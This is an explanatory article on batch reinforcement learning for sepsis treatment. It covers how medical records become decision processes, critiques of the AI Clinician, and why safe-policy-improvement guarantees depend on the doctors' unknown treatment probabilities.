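# Batch reinforcement learning from medical records when the doctors' policy is unknown: what happens to safety guarantees

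## Learning treatment policies from medical records

Batch reinforcement learning, also called offline reinforcement learning, computes a decision rule from a fixed set of past records, without trying out new decisions. In medicine, the records are patients' charts and the rule is a treatment policy, which gives the probability of choosing each available treatment for each condition a patient may be in. Researchers hope to find policies under which more patients survive than under the doctors whose decisions the charts record. They cannot try such a policy on patients just to see whether it works, so much of the theory concerns guarantees, derived from the records beforehand, that a new policy will do no worse than current practice. Many of these guarantees depend on knowing the probabilities with which the doctors chose their treatments, but the charts show only which treatments they chose.

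The field's standard test case is sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. Over 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital. Intensive care doctors maintain a septic patient's blood pressure mainly with intravenous fluids, which increase blood volume, and vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors traditionally aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, give fluid until it brings no further improvement (usually at least 30 mL per kilogram of body weight), and then start vasopressors if the shock persists.

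There is still no agreement on how much fluid to give patients with sepsis, or how early to start vasopressors. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) reviews recent randomised trials in which restrictive and liberal fluid strategies led to similar mortality. Reinforcement learning is attractive here because a policy might still improve outcomes by giving fluid to the patients it helps and withholding it from those it harms. However, the trials would also have found similar mortality if there were little to gain from tailoring fluid to each patient.

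### From chart to decision process

Much of the sepsis research uses one database, MIMIC-III. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes it as holding anonymised records of over 60,000 intensive care admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012. Credentialed researchers can get access. Vital signs and laboratory results are recorded at different, irregular intervals, and drug doses whenever someone changes them. To apply reinforcement learning, researchers convert these records into a more regular form, a Markov decision process (MDP). Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built an MDP from 17,083 MIMIC-III admissions for their AI Clinician system, and most later sepsis studies have followed its outline.

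They cut each stay into four-hour time steps, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. For each step they took 48 variables, such as age, vital signs and laboratory values, and a clustering algorithm sorted the results into 750 groups of similar patients, which are the states. A treatment (an "action") combines the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose given during the four hours. Each has five levels, none and four ranges of dose, so there are 25 possible treatments. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that a patient in state s who receives treatment a is in state s′ four hours later.

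The reward defines success. In the AI Clinician it was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor, here 0.99, so an outcome three days (18 steps) ahead keeps 83% of its weight.

A trajectory is the record of one patient's states, treatments and rewards over time. For example, a woman with low blood pressure starts in state 212 and receives a large volume of fluid and no vasopressor. Four hours later, her measurements put her in state 87, and her doctor adds a low dose of vasopressor. The record continues this way until she goes home, and its last entry is a reward of +100.

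The Markov assumption is that the current state and treatment are all one needs to predict the next state. The 750 clusters probably do not capture enough of a patient's history for this to hold. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) ran a similar pipeline with 100 clusters, then repeated it with different random starting points for the clustering. The recommended treatments matched those from the first run only 26% of the time.

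A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each treatment in each state. Its value, V(π), is the expected total of discounted rewards if doctors were to follow it:

V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

With a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death, and no discounting, a policy's value is its survival rate. The behaviour policy, π_b, is the policy that produced the recorded decisions, which here is the treating doctors' policy. The target policy is the new policy that someone proposes or wants to evaluate. The baseline is the policy whose value the new policy must at least match, usually the behaviour policy but sometimes a written guideline.

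### Why rare treatments mislead

In a game or a simulator, a learning algorithm explores by occasionally taking a random action and updating its estimates based on what happens. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that this is often neither feasible nor safe with patients, so the algorithm has to learn from a fixed set of past records.

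The textbook way to solve an MDP is dynamic programming. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from giving treatment a in state s and choosing the best treatment at every later step. Then

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

where R is the immediate reward, the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next treatments a′. Starting from any guess, one applies the equation again and again until the numbers settle, then picks the treatment with the highest Q in each state. As Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, note, the method presupposes a complete and accurate model. Medical records supply only estimates: of all the times doctors gave treatment a in state s, the share that led to s′.

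Suppose that in one state 200 patients received a moderate vasopressor dose and 120 of them lived, while two others received no vasopressor and both lived. Estimated survival is then 60% with the drug and 100% without it. If true survival without the drug were 40%, both patients would still survive 16% of the time. Such flukes are bound to occur across thousands of state-treatment pairs, and taking the highest estimate among 25 treatments selects for them. The algorithm then uses the inflated estimate to value every state that leads to this one. In a simulator, it would try the treatment again and the estimate would fall, but a fixed dataset provides no new trials to correct it.

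The AI Clinician is an example of how thin the data can get. Its 750 states and 25 treatments make 18,750 state-treatment pairs. The training set held 13,666 admissions of roughly 14 steps each, which would be about ten decisions per pair if they were spread evenly, but they are not. In the second database, which the researchers used for testing, patients were on vasopressors 17% of the time, so the 20 treatments that include a vasopressor shared about a sixth of all decisions.

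Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) summarise the theory in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*. Dynamic programming on a batch finds the policy that is optimal in the MDP most likely to have generated the data. The known bound on its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the rarest state-treatment pair appears in the batch. Even in very small problems, that number is almost always zero, and the resulting policies can perform terribly in the real environment.

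Gottesman and colleagues learned sepsis treatment policies that tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ failure. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. There were hardly any untreated ones to show that doing nothing is worse. The model also overestimated the value of its own policy. With a discount factor of 0.95 and stays of 13 steps on average, a policy under which nobody died would have a value of about 50 on the scale from −100 to +100, but the model estimated 70 for its policy.

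One precaution is to forbid treatments that doctors rarely chose. Komorowski and colleagues dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) later defended the system in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, reporting that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the recommended treatment. That is reassuring about those states, but in the other 237, nearly a third, doctors chose the recommended treatment 5% of the time or less.

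### The safe policy improvement criterion

A more principled response is to state how much risk of doing worse is acceptable and to demand a method that keeps within it. Simão and colleagues give the usual criterion, here with V for the value in the real environment:

P( V(π) ≥ V(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

In words: with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is no more than ζ below the baseline's.

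ζ (zeta) is a tolerance, in units of the reward. If the value is a survival rate, the baseline's is 80% and ζ is 0.01, then a new policy with 79% survival still passes. Over 10,000 patients that is up to 100 additional deaths within the terms of the guarantee. On the AI Clinician's scale, ignoring discounting, the same tolerance would be ζ = 2. So "safe" can mean rather little unless one asks what ζ is.

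δ (delta) is the chance that the guarantee fails, and it is easy to misread as a share of patients. The probability is over datasets. Imagine a hundred hospitals with the same kind of patients and doctors, each running the same method on its own records with δ = 0.05. On average at most five of them would end up with a policy below the tolerance, and all the patients in those five would be under it. How far below, the criterion leaves open.

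This definition does not protect individual patients, because V is an average. A policy that raises survival by three points in one half of patients and lowers it by two in the other half counts as an improvement. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) therefore calls for separate checks on subgroups before anyone relies on an average.

The baseline may also be poor. If doctors habitually give too much fluid, a policy that copies them exactly satisfies the criterion with ζ and δ both at zero.

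The guarantee is also only as good as the reward. Much sepsis AI is built on the premise that the illness is always reversible and each death is a failure of treatment, which the AI Clinician's first author has since questioned. In *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?*, Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) argue that for some frail patients sepsis is the natural end of life, and that aggressive treatment may only prolong their suffering. A reward that counts only survival ranks the aggressive policy higher whenever it adds any survivors.

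Methods for meeting the criterion take one of two approaches, and both require the doctors' policy, π_b. One reweights past trajectories by how likely they are under the new policy relative to π_b. The other follows the doctors' choices where there is little data.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

Komorowski and colleagues aimed for a similar guarantee for the AI Clinician but did not prove one. They learned 500 policies from different clusterings, kept the one with the highest 95% lower confidence bound on its estimated value, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from a separate American database. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the learned policy and 56.9 for the doctors' policy. The learned policy would have given less fluid on average than the doctors did and had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses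 were close to the recommended ones. No patient had been treated on the system's advice when Imperial College London told the public, in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, that the system had matched or bettered the doctors' decision 98% of the time.

Gottesman and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the AI Clinician, published the most damaging analysis of such evaluations in May 2018, some months before the AI Clinician paper. They evaluated their own policy, learned from MIMIC-III sepsis patients with 750 clusters. Of 3,855 test patients, on average only 25 had received exactly the treatments the policy recommended and so contributed to the estimate. Those 25 had stayed for an average of 3.7 time steps, compared with 13 for the whole cohort. Under one standard estimator, never treating anybody scored best, because the only patients whose records matched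 that policy were those well enough to go without treatment.

They also plotted mortality against the gap between the given and the recommended dose, the same kind of evidence as the AI Clinician's finding about matching doses. Mortality was lowest at a gap of zero, as one would hope, but the curve had the same shape for a policy that picks treatments at random and for one that never treats. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, and most dose ranges are close to zero, which is enough to produce this shape.

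Jeter and colleagues (2019) made a second critique after publication, in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They found that a zero-drug policy usually scored above the doctors, objected to the four-hour steps, and showed one patient for whom their own version of the system gave odd advice. Komorowski and colleagues replied that Jeter's group had used a different model on 5,366 selected patients and that one trajectory proves nothing, and both points seem fair.

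Their answer on the zero-drug policy is weaker. They agreed that the estimator uses only the healthiest patients when it scores that policy, but denied that this could explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician favours more vasopressor. That argument rules out one bias, but it does not show that the patients whose treatment happened to match the AI Clinician's advice were numerous or typical. They also conceded that four hours is "quite coarse", that a patient given a litre too much and later a litre too little had counted as a perfect match, and that the system was far from ready for clinical use.

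In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours. They got the best and most stable results overall with one- and two-hour steps and a fixed estimate of the doctors' policy. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) tried the AI Clinician on emergency department data and reported difficulties in transferring it to that setting.

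Evidence from the bedside is scarcer. The UK's Health Research Authority lists *AI Clinician XP1*, a passive evaluation in a working hospital, sponsored by Imperial. *AI Clinician XP2*, a study of the system running in real time, was planned to enrol 64 participants and finish in June 2023. Its registry entry has not changed since February 2023 and gives the status as unknown. Nguyen and colleagues still class most of the reinforcement learning evidence on fluids as retrospective and hypothesis-generating.

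Newer studies address narrower questions. The OVISS study used reinforcement learning to decide when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, to norepinephrine, the usual first one. The learned policy added vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.37 for doctors, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. *ABC's of AI*, a guide to reading such studies, advises caution because the estimated mortality benefit was larger than the randomised trials of vasopressin would suggest. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a randomised trial in which hospitals start vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min. The trial compares early with late starts and does not test the learned policy itself.

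## What medical records leave out about how doctors decide

A website's software can compute a probability for recommending each article, draw one at random and store its probability next to the reader's click. Anyone who later evaluates a different recommendation rule can then find π_b in the log. A randomised trial also provides π_b, because the protocol fixes each patient's chance of each treatment in advance. Intensive care charts record doses, times and measurements, but not the probability that the doctor would choose each treatment.

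Charts don't record how likely the doctor was to choose each available treatment, and they leave out part of what the doctor saw and knew. They also often fail to identify the doctor, team or protocol behind a decision. Filling one of these gaps can leave the others open. For example, a researcher who knew exactly how often doctors gave vasopressors in a given state would still not know why some patients in that state got them and others did not, or whether every doctor in the unit behaved alike.

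### A choice without its probability

Doctors choose treatments deliberately, not at random. A doctor who has examined a patient may be certain about giving fluid. If doctors gave fluid to 30% of the patients in some recorded state, that figure reflects differences between patients that the state leaves out, differences between doctors, and perhaps some real arbitrariness. It also depends on how researchers define the state. If they split one cluster of patients into two, each new cluster has its own probability, and neither has to be close to 30%.

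Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, learned a policy for hourly sepsis treatment from MIMIC-III. They note that most unbiased methods for evaluating a new policy require a known behaviour policy, and that the policy of human clinicians is unknown. They moved their evaluation results to the supplement and did not claim that their policy would outperform doctors. Matsson (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, describes the more usual response, which is to fit a model of the doctors' behaviour and use its probabilities in place of the unknown true ones.

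### Orders and delivered doses

The treatment is the one part of the decision that the chart does contain, and even that can be uncertain. Zhao warns that a recorded "action" may be what was ordered rather than what was given. Hospitals typically record orders and administrations in separate tables, and the infusion pump has its own log. The three can disagree, and *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support* treats the pump data as the true record of what the patient is getting.

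*Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit* (Pham, Tachinardi and colleagues, 2026) compared electronic records with what a researcher read from the pumps at the bedside. Over 110 observations of 27 ventilated children, the doses of continuous infusions matched the order table 31% of the time on average, and the administration table was no better. Most errors in the administration table were drugs that were running but not recorded, or recorded but not running. For norepinephrine, the median error rate was 100% in both tables. Recorded ventilator settings, by contrast, matched the bedside readings almost perfectly.

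These figures probably overstate the problem for sepsis research. The study covered one children's unit, required an exact match, and compared each pump reading with the nearest entry up to 24 hours away, so if a nurse changed the dose in between, it counted as an error. *Evaluation of Intravenous Administration of Anti-Infective Agents and Documentation Quality*, a larger study of surgical wards, found discrepancies in 22.6% of 5,016 drug administrations. About two-thirds of those were only documentation errors, which leaves roughly 7% of administrations with an error in giving the drug.

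Some treatments are never charted. *Mind the Gap* (Raimann, König and colleagues, 2024) compared digital intensive care records with paper checklists of every bolus (a single quick dose) of sedatives, painkillers and catecholamines (the drug family that includes norepinephrine), and found massive under-documentation. Spoken orders are another weak point, and were involved in 37 of the 58 administration errors in *Understanding the Nature of Medication Errors in an ICU*.

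The difference between the ordered dose and the delivered dose matters more for reinforcement learning than for an audit. The behaviour policy describes what the doctor decided, so the order is the better record of it. The transition probabilities describe what the drug did to the patient, so estimating them requires the delivered dose. If a dataset has only one treatment column, the same entry has to be used to estimate both.

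### What the doctor saw and knew

Whether to give a patient in shock more fluid or a vasopressor depends on why the blood pressure is low. There may be too little blood in circulation, the vessels may have dilated, or both. According to Nanayakkara and colleagues, clinicians determine the cause by an implicit diagnosis, and the records usually hold too little data to tell whether the heart is pumping adequately. At the bedside, a doctor can look at the patient's skin, watch her breathe and remember how she responded to the last litre of fluid. Some of these observations are never written down, and others may go into free-text notes, which are not among the AI Clinician's 48 variables.

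In Nanayakkara and colleagues' results, the learned policy consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, while doctors had given them only about 40% of the time, and less and less often during the last ten hours. They point out that families, after talking to the physician, often decide to stop extraordinary measures, and that their training data did not include those decisions. The decline therefore may not mean that doctors gave up too early. The recorded state mixed patients whom doctors were still trying to save with patients whom they were allowing to die, so an estimate of "the doctors' policy" in that state averages over both intentions.

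Missing measurements carry information too. A worried doctor orders more blood tests, so a missing test may mean that the patient looked well. Zhao notes that filling in missing values, a routine step in preparing the data, can erase that information.

Any comparison of treatments is biased if the recorded state omits a factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Matsson adds that no statistical test can verify that the state contains all such factors.

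### Who decided

Papers on sepsis refer to "the clinician policy" as if one person had made every decision. In *Quantifying Nurse and Physician Clinical Performance for Mechanically Ventilated Patients* (Chesley, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an intensive care stay involved about 3.5 physicians and 17 nurses on average. The researchers had to reconstruct who was responsible from progress notes and login data, and still could not identify a physician for 7.9% of the four-hour intervals. Researchers have also been unable to link individual nurses to patients at scale, according to *The Use of Electronic Health Record Metadata to Identify Nurse-Patient Assignments* (Riman, Davis and colleagues, 2022).

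Nurses also influence treatment because they handle the vasopressors. *Knowledge, attitude, and practice of vasoactive agents infusions* lists starting, adjusting and weaning these drugs among their tasks, and cites an Australian study in which nurses often kept blood pressure above the target range to be safe. However, the review *Nurse autonomy in the management of vasoactive drugs* reports that regional nursing councils in Brazil reserve dose changes for physicians, while recent studies describe such changes as part of nurses' work. Where nurses adjust the infusion, the dose that the AI Clinician counts as the doctor's action may reflect the nurse's judgment as much as the doctor's. The dose may also come mainly from an order set, a ready-made bundle of orders that a doctor accepts with one click.

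Clinicians can differ widely in how often they prescribe the same treatment. Soni, Minturn and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Corticosteroid Prescribing Practices for Patients With Septic Shock*, studied 5,322 patients, 174 physicians and 26 intensive care units in one American health system. Guidelines suggest corticosteroids for septic shock but leave room for judgement, and 24.3% of the patients got them within two days of starting vasopressors. Among physicians with at least ten of these patients, the rate ranged from 2.9% to 83.3%.

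That range is a bit misleading, because a doctor with ten patients can have an extreme rate by chance, and some doctors see sicker patients. After adjusting for patient and physician characteristics, Soni and colleagues attributed 10.1% of the variation to the physician and 16.5% to the unit. In their model, the typical odds ratio between two randomly picked physicians was 1.35, so a patient with a 24% chance of getting steroids from the lower prescriber would have about a 30% chance with the higher one. That difference is real but much smaller than the gap between 3% and 83%. Frequent prescribers also started steroids at lower vasopressor doses, which suggests that they had different thresholds as well as different patients.

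Doctors' habits also change over time. *Vasopressin versus norepinephrine in septic shock* looked at the hospital that had coordinated VASST, a large randomised trial of vasopressin. After the trial was published, doctors there used significantly lower doses of the drug and, the study suggests, chose patients for it more selectively. The baseline that matters to a patient is what doctors do now, but MIMIC-III pools over a decade of decisions, and a policy estimated from all of them may not describe any single year.

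### Two doctors with the same recorded state

Suppose doctors A and B each treat half of the patients in state 212. A gives a vasopressor to 90% of his or her patients, and B to 10%. The pooled records show a rate of 50%, which matches neither doctor's policy. Whether 50% is therefore the wrong baseline depends on how patients are assigned to doctors and how many decisions each doctor makes.

Take a single decision, and let a rota allocate the patients, so that which doctor a patient gets has nothing to do with how she would fare. Assume too that neither doctor acts on anything relevant outside the recorded state. Say 70% survive with the drug and 60% without. Then 69% of A's patients survive and 61% of B's, or 65% overall. Tossing a coin for each patient would also give 65%. In general, if P(d | s) is the share of patients in state s who go to doctor d, the pooled policy is

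π̄(a | s) = Σ P(d | s) π_d(a | s)

with the sum running over doctors. Its value equals the average outcome of actual practice as long as treatment a would have the same expected result in every doctor's patients. So the pooled policy is a valid baseline here, although what it protects is the unit's average. A new policy with 66% survival would pass, and A's patients would be worse off under it.

Not knowing which doctor treated each patient can be harmless for evaluation. To estimate survival if everyone got the drug, one can weight each treated patient by the inverse of their own doctor's prescribing rate (1/0.9 or 1/0.1), or weight them all by the inverse of the pooled rate (1/0.5). *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) proves that the pooled weights are unbiased for single decisions, and uses them because separate weights for each doctor (in its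 setting, each logging system) have needlessly high variance. *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies* (Kallus, Saito and Uehara, 2020) derives the estimator with the lowest possible variance for such data.

Now let each doctor stay with the patient for two decisions, and suppose the recorded state is 212 both times.

| Treatments given | A's patients | B's patients | All patients | Pooled policy predicts |
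|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, then drug | 81% | 1% | 41% | 25% |
| Drug, then none | 9% | 9% | 9% | 25% |
| None, then drug | 9% | 9% | 9% | 25% |
| None, then none | 1% | 81% | 41% | 25% |

If 80% of patients survive when treatment is steady and 60% when it switches, actual practice saves 76.4% of patients. The pooled policy switches far more often than either doctor and would save 70%. A new policy with 73% survival would look like a safe improvement on the pooled policy but would be worse than current care.

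The baseline fails here because the outcome depends on the earlier treatment, which the recorded state omits. If the state contained everything that affects what happens next, the pooled policy would match the value of actual practice (discounting aside), even with persistent doctors. But the states in use are probably incomplete.

Weights for whole trajectories are wrong regardless. For a target policy that always gives the drug, the pooled policy implies a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4 for each patient who got it twice. These patients make up 41% of the total, and 80% of them survive, so the estimated survival rate is 0.41 × 4 × 0.8, or 131%. Using the true probability of the sequence, 0.41, changes the weight to 1/0.41 and gives the correct estimate of 80%.

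The pooled policy can also fail when sicker patients go to one doctor. Suppose again that there is only one decision, and that half of the patients in state 212 are severely ill in a way the chart does not capture. These patients all go to A, and their survival rate is 50% with the drug and 30% without it. B sees the milder cases, who have a 90% chance of survival either way. Actual practice saves 69% of patients. The pooled policy, applied to everyone alike, would save 65%, because it withholds the drug from many who need it.

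In the record, 54% of patients who got the drug survived, compared with 84% of those who did not. A policy of never giving it therefore appears to beat current practice by 15 points, but it would really save only 60% of patients, compared with 69% under current practice. If the chart named the doctor, comparing treatments within each doctor's patients would expose the mistake in this example, unless doctor A also reserved the drug for the sickest of the severe cases.

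Real units have some of both problems. *Intensivists' base specialty of training is associated with variations in mortality* describes Calgary hospitals where intensive care specialists worked one-week shifts and trainees covered the nights. One person's habits could therefore shape many consecutive decisions. Patients in the same week also shared a doctor, whereas Simão and colleagues assume that trajectories are independent and all come from one baseline.

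Evidence on sorting is more encouraging, at least within hospitals. Chesley and colleagues found no significant relation between clinicians' estimated performance and how ill their patients were initially. But their severity score uses recorded measurements, so they could not detect sorting by anything the chart omits, and they studied performance rather than prescribing habits. Sorting between units is deliberate. One of the Calgary units took trauma and neurosurgical cases, and another took vascular surgery. Since Soni and colleagues found more variation between units than between physicians, pooling units looks riskier to me than pooling the doctors on one rota.

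### Decisions forced into time windows

Preparing medical records for an algorithm can discard information that the chart contained. Doctors and nurses act when something happens, which may be minutes or hours after their last action, but most studies group these actions into equal time windows. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured the harm this causes, first in real records and then in a simulated trial.

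The real records came from 12,238 patients on insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. The researchers looked for high glucose readings followed by an increase in insulin, and low readings followed by a reduction. The median delay was 14 minutes for increases and 8 minutes for reductions. Suppose a nurse sees high glucose at 10:10 and raises the insulin at 10:24. With windows from 4:00 to 8:00 and from 8:00 to 12:00, the recommended method pairs the increase with the average glucose of the earlier window, which may have been normal. The high reading then appears in the next state, as though the extra insulin had caused it. Over 70% of the pairs were reversed like this, and wider windows reversed more of them. A behaviour policy estimated from such data would show staff raising insulin for patients with normal glucose.

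For the trial, Frost and colleagues used 30 virtual patients from a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. A trained program acted as a competent but imperfect clinician, making decisions at random intervals of 10 minutes to 2 hours. It generated 10 million recorded steps from 18 of the patients. The researchers kept one copy of the data with its original timing and made others with 10-minute steps, 2-hour windows and 4-hour windows. They trained each of three algorithms 50 times on each copy, then tested the resulting policies on six patients who were not in the training data.

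With natural timing, both algorithms that try to improve on the clinician did so substantially. With 4-hour windows, the width the AI Clinician used, every algorithm did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than with natural timing. This included the third algorithm, behavioural cloning, which only tries to imitate the recorded decisions. Decisions came about every 65 minutes on average, so a 4-hour window merged three or four of them into one, and the merged data no longer reflected the clinician's policy.

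The standard retrospective check, fitted Q-evaluation, did not reveal this. On the 2-hour and 4-hour data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. It predicts a policy's return from the dataset without using behaviour probabilities, so knowing π_b would not have helped.

The effect may differ in size in sepsis. The simulated clinician's timing was random, whereas real staff act sooner when a patient deteriorates, and Frost and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator may be more sensitive to lost detail because it has few variables. Sun and Tang's better results with one- and two-hour steps in sepsis are consistent with the effect, but they come from retrospective evaluation, whose reliability is in doubt. Of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had resampled their data, and only one explicitly modelled the irregular timing of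 decisions.

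## Where safety guarantees use the doctors' policy

The safety criterion compares V(π) with V(π_b). A hospital can estimate V(π_b) from its records without knowing the treatment probabilities. But the two approaches to meeting the criterion both need those probabilities. Reweighting divides by π_b, and following the doctors where data are scarce requires reproducing π_b.

Computer scientists developed both kinds of method with systems in mind whose behaviour policy is a program, such as software that picks advertisements. Meeting the requirement takes no extra work in those systems. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) defend the assumption of a known baseline by arguing that most datasets come from an earlier algorithm, and they list pharmaceutical treatment among their examples. A year later, two of the three wrote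 with Simão that the policy is often unavailable in medicine.

### The value to beat

In one example, a hospital decides once a day whether to give each patient a diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys remove excess fluid. It has records of 29,765 admissions with eight daily decisions each, or 238,120 decisions in total. Its analysts sort the patients' conditions into 60 states, which makes 120 state-treatment pairs with two treatments (drug or no drug). If the decisions were spread evenly, each pair would have about 1,984. The reward is again 1 for survival and 0 for death, without discounting, so every value is a survival rate between 0 and 1.

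Suppose 85% of these patients survived. The hospital's doctors treated all of them, so 85% is an estimate of V(π_b), with a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. The calculation doesn't use treatment probabilities or states. It works even when a pooled policy would be misleading, as with the two doctors who each stuck to one habit.

The average outcome in the records can be used as the baseline's value, without reweighting, only if the baseline is what the doctors actually did. If the hospital wants to match a written guideline that its doctors followed some of the time, it needs to estimate the guideline's value by reweighting the records, as it would for any new policy.

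### Reweighting past patients

No patient in the records was treated under the new policy, so evidence about it has to come from patients who happened to get what it would have recommended. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, show how to turn such patients into a lower bound on V(π). They multiply each patient's return R by the importance weight:

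X = R × [π(a₁ | s₁) / π_b(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a₈ | s₈) / π_b(a₈ | s₈)]

Suppose the new policy recommends one treatment in each state, and the doctors choose that treatment 80% of the time, whatever the state. A patient who got the recommended treatment on all eight days has a weight of 1/0.8⁸, or about 6, and every other patient has a weight of 0. About 17% of patients match on all eight days, so each of them represents about six patients. As long as the recorded state contains everything that matters, the expected value of X equals V(π).

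An average of such numbers can still be far off by luck, especially if a few patients carry enormous weights. Concentration inequalities limit how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, but the standard ones depend on the largest value that X could possibly take. In a simulated task with 20 decisions, in which a weak car has to get up a hill, that maximum was about 2.5 billion, although the largest value in 100,000 trajectories was only around 316. Thomas and colleagues therefore cap each X at some number c. Capping can only lower the expected value, so a lower bound for the capped returns is also one for V(π). With probability at least 1 − δ,

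V(π) ≥ m − √( 2v ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where m and v are the mean and variance of the capped values and n is the number of trajectories. A twentieth of the data serves to choose c and the rest to compute the bound. In the car task the average was 0.191 and the 95% lower bound 0.154. A standard inequality, the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound, gave −5,831,000 on the same data, for a quantity that cannot be negative.

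*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), by the same three researchers, builds a complete improvement method on this bound. The method uses a fifth of the trajectories to search for one candidate policy and the rest to test it once. The candidate passes if its lower bound is at least the value to beat. Otherwise the method returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays. The data are split so that only one policy is tested, because each bad policy has up to a δ chance of passing and testing many on the same data would raise the chance that at least one passes. Repeating the whole procedure also raises this chance. The 2015 paper put the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds at no more than 2δ, which Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected to kδ. A hospital that updates its policy every year at δ = 0.05 could therefore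 have up to a 25% chance of accepting at least one bad policy within five years.

The difficulty of the test depends mostly on how often the doctors already do what the new policy recommends. The table applies the test to the diuretic example, assuming the new policy would actually save 90% of patients. After both splits, 22,621 patients remain for computing the bound, and the last column shows what the hospital could typically expect.

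| Doctors' daily agreement with the new policy | Patients matching on all eight days | Weight of each | 95% lower bound on survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 2.3 | 88% |
| 80% | 17% | 6.0 | 86% |
| 70% | 6% | 17 | 82% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 256 | 53% |

The policy is five points better than the doctors in all four rows, but it passes only in the first two when the value to beat is 85%. In the last row, only about 88 patients contribute to the estimate.

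At 80% agreement, the new policy passes by a smaller margin than it appears to, because the 85% is also an estimate. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set the value to beat to an empirical estimate of the old policy's performance, and δ does not cover the error in that estimate. One fix is to use half of δ for an upper bound on the doctors' survival rate and half for the lower bound on the new policy's. The new policy then fails, because its lower bound falls to 85.5% while the doctors' upper bound is 85.8%.

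### Which steps need the probabilities

The method starts from trajectories "each labeled by the policy that generated it", but a medical chart has no such label. Every weight has the doctors' policy, π_b, in its denominator. The theorem behind the bound requires the expected value of X to be at most V(π), which holds with the correct probabilities but may not hold with others. If the real agreement is 80% a day and an analyst enters 78%, the weight of a matching patient rises from 6.0 to 7.3, and the estimated survival rate rises from 90% to 110%. An estimate above 100% would attract attention, but the same error applied to a policy with 70% survival gives a believable 86%.

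The remaining steps assume the weighted returns are correct, so they offer no protection against wrong weights. The search for a candidate also uses weights, but mistakes there do less harm because any poor candidate they produce still has to pass a test on other patients.

If the new policy sometimes recommends a treatment that the doctors never gave, the records contain no patients who received it, and the weighted average in effect counts their missing returns as zero. Thomas and colleagues scale all returns to lie between 0 and 1, so the omission can only lower the estimate, and the bound remains valid. A policy that relies on untried treatments will therefore tend to fail the test. Rewards between −100 and +100, like the AI Clinician's, would need rescaling before this argument applied.

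Even with known probabilities, the method needs a lot of data. Thomas and colleagues also tested it on advertising, using a simulator fitted to data from a large company's website, with 20 decisions per visitor. The new policy raised the expected number of clicks per visitor from 0.0765 to 0.086, a gain of 12%. It took two million trajectories to show any improvement with 95% confidence. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could collect that many in perhaps a week or two. The hospital in the example would need almost 70 times its present records to have as many.

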